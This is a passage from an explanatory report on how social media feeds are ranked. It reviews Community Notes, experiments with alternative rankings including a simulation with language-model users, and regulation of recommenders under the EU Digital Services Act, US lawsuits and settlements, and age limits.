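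Laprevotte estimates that under X's present system a single established account can suppress 24 percent of the notes it targets. The proposed alternative is to publish a note as soon as its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes X has already published, on eight measures that include support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. In a replay of past data, this rule added 35,945 notes to those X had published. Users to whom X had shown notes at random rated the additions about as helpful as the notes that only X's system chose (86 percent of ratings in both cases), but less helpful than X's published notes as a whole (91 percent). The rule cut the share of targeted notes that a single account could suppress to 6 percent, but it also made bad notes easier to promote. Five accounts working together could get 18 percent of the notes they targeted published, up from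 4 percent.

In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) argue that after the model has accounted for viewpoint, a careless rater influences its estimate of a note's helpfulness as much as a careful one. They propose estimating each rater's quality so that the system needs fewer ratings to reach a decision and is harder to manipulate.

The switch to bridging may have changed how contributors rate notes. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after it. Contributors' viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, and a measure of how neatly their ratings of each other split them into opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Over the same period, negative ratings rose from 32 to 39 percent of interactions. Contributors apparently disagreed more often, but their disagreements followed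 the two camps less closely. The new rule also decided fewer notes than the old one. Independent judges rated the later notes higher, but they judged only 80 from each period, so the difference could be due to chance. The study can't show that the new rule caused any of these changes, because the programme was also growing and changing in other ways.

Meta has adopted X's method for its own platforms, but there is little sign that coverage is better. Laprevotte cites a March 2026 report from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. According to the report, Meta's version published only 6 percent of proposed notes.

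### Five rankings on three platforms

Community Notes controls what appears beneath a post but doesn't set the order of a feed. The largest test of feeds ranked for goals other than engagement is Stray, Baker and colleagues' (2026) *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. The organisers invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms and chose three after a panel of experts had judged them. They added two of their own that used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the project.

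A browser extension passed participants' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds through the researchers' server, which could move, remove or add posts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankings or to a control group with unaltered feeds. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the American presidential election. The control group's feeds also passed through the server, with the same half-second delay, so that participants couldn't tell from the loading time whether their feeds were being altered.

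| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No significant change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | No significant change |
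| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties' average supporters to value | No significant change |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources, on topics that suited the reader, up to 15 percent of the feed | −0.044 SD |

The researchers had registered in advance that their main analysis would pool all five. They compared how much each treated person's answers had changed since the opening survey with the change in the control group. Affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, on an index that combined ratings of warmth towards each party with questions about having friends from each. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees on the 100-point scale, because they felt slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their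 own.

Stray and colleagues equate the 1.5 degrees with two and a half years of the national rise in polarization. On the full index, the experiment reversed only about one year of the rise, based on an estimate that affective polarization has grown by a little under 0.03 SD a year. An effect of this size is close to the smallest that the Facebook experiment of 2020 could have detected, so its null result doesn't contradict this one. The experiment that moved hostile posts down on X found a 2.1-degree change, but in warmth towards the other party alone.

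On average, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The researchers don't know why X differed. Diverse Approval was the exception, since it reduced time on X and had no significant effect on the other two. All the average changes were under 25 seconds a day, which suggests that a platform can change its ranking goal without losing much of its users' time, at least on desktop computers. The increase on X also suggests that its own ranking wasn't getting as much time from these users as it could have.

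The users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD), whereas the diversified feed on Bluesky raised users' enjoyment. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, both of which put posts from unfamiliar accounts into the feed. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that there was no chance to refine the rankings with users first, and that news about the other side may simply be dispiriting.

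The experiment found no significant change in wellbeing, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. Even Add News didn't improve people's knowledge of the news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

### How much larger would the effect be?

The researchers expect a bigger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. Their extension didn't work on phones, and participants had to do at least 30 percent of their social media use on a desktop. If a typical participant did half of it there, and the effect grew in proportion to exposure, a ranking that also covered phones would narrow the gap by 3 degrees instead of 1.5. Nobody has tested whether the effect grows that way.

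They also expect less polarized users to share less polarizing posts, and journalists and politicians to write differently if the feed rewarded different things. The experiment couldn't measure these platform-wide effects. Using the ranking across a whole platform could also reduce its benefit, if creators learned to exploit flaws in how it measures quality. The team had to drop a classifier meant to recognise nuance because it mostly recognised long comments. This was only a technical problem in a six-month trial with scattered users, but on a whole platform writers would have learned to write longer comments.

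Drop-out makes the estimate less certain. Of 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis, and 3,739 completed the final survey. The polarization result depends on fewer than those 9,386 people, because measuring a change in attitude requires a later survey as well as the opening one. The researchers found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, and the results held when they required two days or two weeks of use instead of one. Drop-out is therefore unlikely to have biased the comparison between groups, but people who keep a research extension for half a year may still respond differently from everyone else. The sample also leaned Democratic, at 62 percent.

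Pooling the five rankings gave the experiment the power to detect a small effect, but the result is an average over quite different feeds. The experiment doesn't identify the best ranking, because the differences between them could be due to chance. All five estimates pointed towards less polarization, which seems more convincing than a single significant result among ten main outcomes. However, every ranking was compared with the same control group, so if that group happened to become slightly more hostile for unrelated reasons, all five would appear to reduce polarization.

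The team argues that even a small effect is worth having, because a ranking can run indefinitely. Quizzes, videos and conversations meant to reduce polarization move people by 5.4 degrees on average, but the effect fades. Most users get used to a new feed within six months, so the result is probably not just due to novelty. It is unknown whether another six months would increase the effect.

### A miniature platform

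A feed that reduces disagreement can still leave everyone with the same wrong answer. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024, with a 2026 version), Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen therefore compared bridging with what they call intelligence-based ranking, which aims to make a group's combined judgement more accurate. Their experiment involved about 1,500 Americans.

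Some 500 people, whom the researchers recruited to be half liberal and half conservative, first voted on 72 short arguments about six topics. They could vote each post up or down, or pass. Another 1,000 people then gave their opinion on each topic from 0 to 100, read a feed of three of the posts, and gave it again. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of five kinds of feed. One picked posts at random. Plain engagement ranking picked the posts with the most votes of either kind. The other three rules depended on who had voted, as in this invented example for a liberal reader:

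| Post | Liberal upvotes | Liberal passes | Conservative upvotes | Which rule puts it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 180 | 30 | 20 | Personalised engagement: most upvotes from the reader's own side |
| Q | 70 | 80 | 70 | Bridging: most even balance of upvotes |
| R | 40 | 130 | 150 | Intelligence-based: most upvotes from the other side plus passes from the reader's own |

The intelligence-based rule selects posts with arguments that the other side finds strong and the reader's own side has neither embraced nor rejected. These posts may contain facts that the reader wouldn't otherwise see. The rule doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it could work on open questions.

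The bridging rule was cruder than the one in Community Notes. It rewarded balance regardless of how much people liked a post, so a post with five upvotes from each side would tie with one that had 150 from each. A feed ranked this way can consist of arguments that neither side likes much.

Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and for these the team measured whether people's answers moved closer together. The other three were forecasts for July 2023, so the team could measure their accuracy later. From the roughly 200 people who saw each feed, the team repeatedly drew groups of 100 and calculated the percentage of comparisons in which a group from one feed improved more than a group from another. A result of 50 percent means no difference.

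| Compared with | Bridging: more consensus | Intelligence-based: more accurate group average | Intelligence-based: more accurate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Random posts | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Plain engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| The other alternative ranking | 33% | 57% | 59% |

Both alternatives did better than personalised engagement ranking, the closest to what large platforms use. But random posts produced more consensus than bridging, and engagement ranking without personalisation produced the most accurate forecasts. Its readers, however, found the posts less civil and more emotional than readers of any other feed did. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, a University of Copenhagen summary for the public, reports that the intelligence-based rule beat engagement ranking, but this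 is true only of the personalised kind.

Readers of the personalised engagement feed gave the posts they saw the most upvotes and rated them the most insightful, but ended up with the least consensus and the least accurate beliefs. Surveys asking people which posts they value are one proposed fix for engagement ranking, but they would not have detected this problem.

The results varied greatly from topic to topic, partly because of how the team scored the forecasts. It counted the outcome as 100 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then squared the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a group's average forecast that July 2023 would be the hottest July on record rises from 50 to 60 after it reads a feed. July did set the record, so the error falls from 2,500 to 1,600. If the month had been slightly cooler and missed the record, the same feed would have raised the error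 to 3,600 and looked harmful. The other two events, that the S&P 500 share index would be lower than in January and that President Biden's approval rating would be above 44 percent, didn't happen. With so few questions, a ranking rule can do well because the arguments it favours happen to support the correct outcomes.

Each topic also had only twelve posts, so one persuasive argument could decide how a feed performed. The groups of 100 were all drawn from the same 200 people and overlapped heavily, so the team ran no significance tests on them. The percentages show how large the differences were in this sample but give little indication of whether they would recur with other people, posts or questions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* presents the study as a first step and stresses that neither alternative was better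 in every case.

### Six fixes in a simulation

Burton's readers each saw one feed about each topic and never wrote or followed anyone, so nothing they did could change what others saw. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam simulated a simple social network where users' actions could change what others saw, but the users were language models instead of people. The models played American social media users and could post, repost and follow one another.

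Three familiar problems appeared without an engagement-predicting algorithm like X's. The simulated users mostly followed their own political side, a few users received most of the attention, and more partisan voices gained more influence. Larooij and Törnberg then tested six proposed remedies, including a chronological feed, a bridging algorithm and hiding follower counts. The improvements were modest, and some remedies eased one problem but worsened another. The chronological feed spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme voices. Bridging weakened the link between partisanship and attention but concentrated attention on fewer accounts.

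Their explanation is a loop between reposting and following. Users repost content that provokes a reaction, the reposts bring new followers to the people who posted it, and the follower network then determines what everyone sees. Changing the ranking rule leaves that network in place. The 2023 X experiment gives this some support, since people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed kept following the activists they had found there.

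The result depends on how well language models imitate people. They learned from online text, in which angry partisans write far more than their share, so their imitations of Republicans and Democrats may be caricatures. Unlike real users, they also don't get bored, log off or know each other offline. Small design choices can affect the result too. Stray and colleagues cite an earlier simulation, published in 2023 by Törnberg and other colleagues, among the evidence that alternative rankings could reduce polarization.

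A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce certain problems. If the problems arise in a network without engagement ranking, then engagement ranking isn't necessary to produce them, at least among users who behave like the simulated ones. The simulation can't show how much of the polarization on Facebook or X comes from that mechanism, or how much a bridging feed would help there. It is useful for choosing what to measure. A platform that tried a bridging feed could record who gains followers as well as how people feel about the other party, and compare several separate communities instead of scattered users. If the simulation is right, attention would become more concentrated in the communities with the new feed, even as partisan accounts lost their advantage.

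## Who decides what a feed optimises

The company that runs a platform decides what its feed optimises, so researchers tested most of the alternative rankings through browser extensions. Legislators, courts and users have begun to contest the company's control, but they disagree about who should decide instead.

### The argument for outside control

Economists justify limits on pollution by arguing that a factory that pays nothing for its smoke will produce too much of it. The same reasoning applies to feeds if they affect people other than their users, platforms don't pay for the harm, and no single user can fix the problem by opting out.

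There is reasonable evidence that social networks affect people who don't use them. VK's growth in Russian cities led to larger protests, which affected everyone who lived there. American students without TikTok accounts were willing to pay for other students to leave the platform. But these cases concern whole networks, not the order of posts, and the effects on non-users aren't always bad, since many Russians would count the protests as a benefit.

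A bad feed does some harm to the platform itself, since unhappy users may leave and advertisers avoid unpleasant pages. But the company loses nothing when its ranking harms somebody who never opens the app, and little when users don't trace a harm back to the feed.

A made-up example shows why users have little reason to opt out of a harmful feed. A platform with 1,000 users in a town of 10,000 people adopts a ranking rule that earns it an extra $1 a year from each user. The rule also causes quarrels that cost each resident 20 cents a year, so the platform gains $1,000 and the town loses $2,000. If all users contribute equally to the quarrels, one person who opts out saves the town $2 but personally saves only a fiftieth of a cent. Hardly anyone would bother, even if everyone understood the problem.

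In 2021 the biologist Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues argued in *Stewardship of Global Collective Behavior* that the study of collective behaviour should become a "crisis discipline" like medicine, conservation biology or climate science, in which researchers advise on urgent decisions before they fully understand the system.

"Stewardship of Global Collective Behavior" argues that digital networks are unlikely to produce good results without deliberate management. A school of fish can escape a predator that most of its members haven't seen, because each fish reacts to its neighbours and natural selection has tuned those reactions over a very long time. Digital networks changed how people react to each other within about two decades. They connected billions of people, let messages travel long distances unaltered, and gave algorithms much of the control over who sees what. Companies built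 these networks to make money, and nothing comparable to natural selection has tested whether they help people decide well together. Complex systems can also change suddenly, so waiting for complete evidence has its own risks.

### Three objections

The harm from feeds is harder to see than the dying patient or vanishing species that a doctor or conservation biologist usually starts with. Most experiments on political attitudes found small changes or none, and leaving Facebook or Instagram improved the average adult's wellbeing only slightly. These experiments treated scattered individuals, so they missed any platform-wide effect. Supporters of regulation can point this out, but it doesn't support their case, because the missing effect could be good or bad.

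Acting early can also backfire. When a Chinese video platform promoted bedtime reminders, late-night viewing rose. Bak-Coleman's argument is therefore more convincing for measures that produce evidence, such as giving researchers data, or that regulators can easily reverse, than for permanent changes to everyone's feed.

Free speech is a more serious obstacle in the United States, where the First Amendment limits what the government can require a publisher to print or leave out. The government can cap screen time or require a chronological option without judging what people say, but to require platforms to push hostile posts down the feed, somebody has to define hostility. Moving hostile posts down made X users warmer towards their political opponents, while switching Facebook users to a chronological feed did not. The measures with the best evidence on polarization are therefore among the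 hardest for a government to impose.

Somebody must also choose the feed's goal, and goals can conflict. In Burton and colleagues' experiment, the rule designed to bring people together did not produce the most accurate forecasts, and Community Notes hides some true corrections because one side rejects them. A government that chose "less division" as the goal could use it to make protests against itself less visible. Leaving the choice to companies doesn't avoid the problem, because a company that ranks posts to increase viewing time has also chosen a goal for the public.

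### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union has tried to regulate feeds without choosing a single goal for them to optimise. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024 and places the heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four of its requirements directly affect feeds.

A platform's terms must set out in plain language the main criteria for its recommendations and why some matter more than others. The terms don't have to include the weights, which X has published, even though a weight can determine which post comes first.

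The largest platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate, fundamental rights, minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing. The law doesn't specify what to do when reducing one risk increases another, so companies decide first, and the European Commission, which enforces the law for the largest platforms, can overrule them. Platforms that minors can use have a further duty to keep them safe, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest adapting recommenders and keeping features that encourage excessive use off by default (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

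The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict someone's interests. This version needn't be chronological. TikTok's shows videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world. It resembles the popularity rankings that made hits larger and less predictable in the music market, so opting out of personalisation on TikTok may expose people to more cumulative advantage.

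Finally, the largest platforms must give researchers access to publicly visible data and, if a national regulator has approved the researchers, some internal data.

### The findings against TikTok

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. These findings resemble charges, and TikTok can contest them before any decision.

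| Date | What the Commission objects to | What it wants TikTok to change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender |
| 24 July | Public accounts that let minors' videos reach anyone | Show minors' videos by default only to users they have accepted, and stop recommending them in the "For You" feed |
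| 6 November | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image | Rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time |

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026), the European Commission accuses TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also considers TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and its parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skill. The mandatory breaks it proposes would probably help some users more than others. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, breaks helped people who were scrolling against their own wishes but left those who were enjoying the feed worse off.

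The European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out the July findings, which concern whose videos the feed shows. If TikTok stopped recommending minors' videos, viewers would see different videos, and teenagers would have less reason to make videos for strangers. An experiment on scattered viewers could not measure the effect on what people post.

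The November findings deal most directly with the ranking. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials call them EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, which may be harmless one at a time but not in the hundreds. They analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts, and used TikTok's internal documents and data. They concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed don't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

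The effect may wear off because a person who taps "not interested" on one dieting video might then watch thirty others to the end, giving the recommender thirty signals in favour of dieting videos and one against. Outsiders can't check this, because the Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. The Commission also hasn't published an estimate of how much harm repeated videos cause. The video experiments by Liu and colleagues tested whether increasingly extreme videos change political opinions, so they don't show how repetition affects mental health, which is the Commission's concern.

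Ranking feeds by what people say they want has limits. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt Twitter feeds from the posts people said they wanted, most of the improvement came from removing posts from the other political side. A teenager preoccupied with their weight may also say they want more dieting videos.

TikTok's own risk report gives a more concrete reason to doubt its safeguards. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the 2025 edition, in which TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing of permitted videos may harm wellbeing. TikTok rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as "medium", based partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against repetition spaces out similar videos that don't break the rules, so removal figures can't show whether users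 still get several videos in a row on the same theme. TikTok also measures its user controls by how many people use them, which is weak evidence of whether they work.

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. According to *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), TikTok told reporters in November that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented how the platform works. The company also said it gives users direct control over what they see.

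If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, doesn't publish its revenue, but Stokel-Walker cites a report that the company hoped to reach $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion. The actual fine would depend on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Commission fined X €120 million under the same law in December 2025, partly for restricting researchers' access to data. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no final decision on any of the three TikTok findings.

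The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act in September 2026. It would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. The European Parliament and member states still have to approve the proposal.

### State laws, trials and settlements in the United States

California and New York passed laws in 2024 that bar platforms from giving minors a personalised "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand while the case against it continued, but blocked a section on like counts. Two months later Meta (2025) filed its own complaint, arguing that the restrictions on personalised feeds violate the First Amendment by stopping the company from curating other people's speech for teenagers.

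In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts by its own standards, as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. But the Court left open the case of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", a description that fits a pure engagement ranker fairly well. Companies therefore have a reason to stress their editorial judgement in court, though they often tell users that the feed reflects users' own tastes. The distinction is not sharp, because employees choose the ranker's weights, and deciding that a reply counts ten times as much as a like involves some judgement.

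Trials have so far led mostly to payments rather than changes to ranking. According to *Meta to Undergo Facebook, Instagram Overhaul as Part of Settlement* (2026), a Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that Meta had used addictive practices to hook children. In New Mexico, a jury awarded $375 million, and a judge then ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The state had also asked for changes to the recommender. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that the judge declined to order them, partly because of the First Amendment and partly because of Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta said it would appeal.

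A settlement can include terms that a court might not order. In August 2026, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay 47 states up to $17 billion, and to change Facebook and Instagram for teenagers. The company admitted no wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes:

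- a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- hidden like counts
- no notifications at night or during school hours
- an option to have a feed that isn't personalised.

*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some observers worried that terms like those in Meta's settlement would not survive constitutional scrutiny if a law or a judge imposed them. Others thought Meta had given up too little. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), the Stanford researcher Jennifer King points out that infinite scroll remains, and the lawyer Meetali Jain objects that the deal relies on parents instead of changing the default algorithms. Paid over ten years, the $17 billion comes to less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue each year.

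About $5 billion of the money, a stricter one-hour limit and a longer night block all depend on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent rules. The condition protects Meta from losing teenagers to its rivals, and it also helps because a limit on one app may simply move teenagers to another. When researchers took Facebook and Instagram users off the ranked feed, some of their time went to TikTok and YouTube. CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns* reports that in September TikTok accepted similar terms for teenagers in Alabama, including the choice of a non-personalised feed, in a settlement worth at least $100 million.

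### Age limits

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has gone further than regulating the feed by requiring large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. In January 2026, the government announced that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

That figure shows that the companies acted, but it doesn't measure how many children opened new accounts with a false age, moved to other apps or felt better. Some of the closed accounts may have been unused, or belonged to children who had several. To judge the policy, researchers would need surveys of the same children before and after the change, and a comparison group, which a nationwide rule doesn't provide.

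An age limit has one advantage over a child opting out alone, because a 14-year-old misses less on Instagram if the whole class leaves together. The American students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok were older but described the same problem. But the limit also takes away what children liked about the platforms, and it doesn't change the feed they get when they turn 16.

The KIDS Act proposal combines the two approaches. Children under 13 could not have ordinary accounts, those aged 13 and 14 would have restricted accounts that their parents supervise, and older teenagers would have their own accounts with safer settings. According to *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026), the supervised accounts would be limited to one hour a day.

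### Letting users choose

In a 2026 survey, 46 percent of Americans said they preferred chronological feeds and 26 percent preferred algorithmic ones. But about three-quarters of the participants in the 2023 experiment on X were already using the ranked feed, although they could have chosen the chronological one. Some may not have known they had a choice, and many people keep an app's default setting. Some may also like the idea of a chronological feed more than the experience of using one, since Milli and colleagues' participants preferred the chronological feed's posts only when those posts were political.

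Users' control over their feed also depends on whether the app keeps their choice. Facebook and Instagram had been switching people who chose a non-profiled feed back to the personalised one when they closed the app, so staying on the non-profiled feed depended more on persistence than on preference. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court, ruling in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, ordered Meta to make both apps keep the user's choice. Meta said it would appeal.

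Users could also choose among rankers that third parties build, such as one that favours local news or one that hides politics. In 2020 a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed this as "middleware", software that sits between the platform and the user and decides what the user sees. Bluesky already works this way.

Competition among rankers would make it harder for writers to optimise for a single formula, and it would give people who know what they want a way to get it. But a ranker needs data, including posts that friends shared only with friends, and somebody has to pay for the computing. Choice also does little to reduce harm to outsiders. The quarrelsome town would be better off if everybody chose a calmer ranker, but each person would choose for themselves, and an enjoyable argument does its reader very little harm.

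### What a later opt-out can undo

Opting out changes only one person's feed. In the invented example from the first section, a new rule removed 5 hostile posts in every 100 from a person's feed when they alone received it and 15 when everyone did. Someone who opts out alone therefore gets a third of the possible reduction, and the rest depends on whether writers stop tailoring their posts to the ranker.

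Switching off X's ranking did not reverse the effect of switching it on, because users kept following the accounts it had introduced them to. Someone who opts out after five years therefore keeps a list of followed accounts partly shaped by the recommender, an influence that someone who opts out on their first day avoids.

A platform could make a late opt-out more useful by showing people which accounts they had followed after a recommendation and letting them unfollow those accounts together. Some people would keep most of them, since recommendations can introduce them to writers they come to value. Nobody has tested whether such a reset would change opinions, and an opinion may last after someone unfollows the account that first prompted it. Habits would also persist after the opt-out, just as people whom researchers paid to use social media less kept using it less after the payments stopped.

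The Meta settlement gives teenagers on Facebook and Instagram the option of a non-personalised feed but leaves the personalised one as the default. If most people keep the default, the option will do little for the average teenager, however much it helps those who choose it. Making the non-personalised feed the default for new accounts would reach more people, before the ranking had shaped whom they follow.

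### What auditors and researchers could detect

Regulators have more access to platforms than outside researchers usually get. The Meta settlement creates an independent auditor who can see the company's raw data, systems and internal messages, and who reports to a committee of state attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but other recommendations aren't binding. Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents probably won't see the underlying data. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that summaries will be public.

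An auditor of this kind can establish whether Meta applies a two-hour limit, but not whether the limit makes teenagers better off. To find that out, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, wants the settlement to include independent measurements of harm. The DSA also requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms, but the platforms pay for these audits, which examine compliance with the law.

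European researchers have had trouble getting any data. In October 2025 the European Commission issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to data, bringing the number of platforms facing such findings to four, including TikTok, Facebook and Instagram (EU Reporter, 2025). Since then, approved researchers have also been able to request internal data, but they must know what to ask for, and platforms can object that a request would expose trade secrets.

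The instruments differ in how much they could reveal about a collective effect:

| Instrument | What outsiders learn | What it could detect of a collective effect |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the ranking | Which signals count | What writers have a reason to post, but not what they do post |
| Risk assessment | Which harms the company considered | Only what the company chose to measure |
| Non-personalised option | How people who switch behave | Nothing beyond individual effects, because their friends' feeds stay the same |
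| Compliance audit | Whether the company follows its rules | Nothing, unless the auditor also measures outcomes |
| Public data | What people post and which posts spread | Changes in the supply of posts and the concentration of attention |
| Internal experiments | What the company's own trials found | A platform-wide effect, if the company treated whole communities |
| A rule for a whole state or country | How a population changes | A platform-wide effect mixed with everything else that changed at the time |

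Researchers can learn more from public data than the table suggests if they know when a ranking changed. After X raised the weight on friends' replies in July 2026, for instance, they could have checked whether angry posts by people with large audiences became rarer over the following months. Without a dated record of changes, they can't tell whether people are responding to the ranking or to the news. Meta's unannounced emergency measures in 2020 caused this kind of confusion. Requiring platforms to publish such a record would cost them little and reveal little that competitors could copy.

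Companies already have some of the experimental evidence. TikTok made design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10 percent of users, according to an internal review that Martin describes from Bloomberg's reporting. Comparing that group with everyone else would help answer the Commission's question of whether such safeguards work. Because the control group was scattered among other users, the comparison would miss any effect that came through changes in the videos people make. The experiment also raises an ethical question, since TikTok withheld a protection from people who didn't know they were taking part.

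The Meta settlement sets up a research foundation, and Meta says it will give the foundation data from users who agree to share it, according to CyberInsider. If a tenth of teenagers agreed, independently of one another, the foundation would have data from both friends in only one friendship in a hundred. Such data would be useful for studying how a person's sleep relates to their scrolling, but poor for studying how friends influence each other, unless the foundation recruited whole schools.

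State and national rules come closest to changing everyone's feed at once. Alabama's teenagers now have limits on TikTok that teenagers in other states may not have. Most of their friends live under the same rules, so comparing them with teenagers elsewhere could capture effects that pass between friends. The comparison would miss effects on creators, who have little reason to change their videos for one state. Because it would rely on a single treated state, any event particular to Alabama could also distort it.

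A regulator could learn more about a change's effects by staggering it. If 24 states, picked at random, adopted a new default feed in January and the other 26 in July, researchers could compare the two groups for six months. Fifty states would provide only fifty independent observations, which is enough to detect a large platform-wide effect but probably not a small one. The Meta settlement instead changes the rules in nearly every participating state at about the same time, so researchers have few states without the new rules to compare against.
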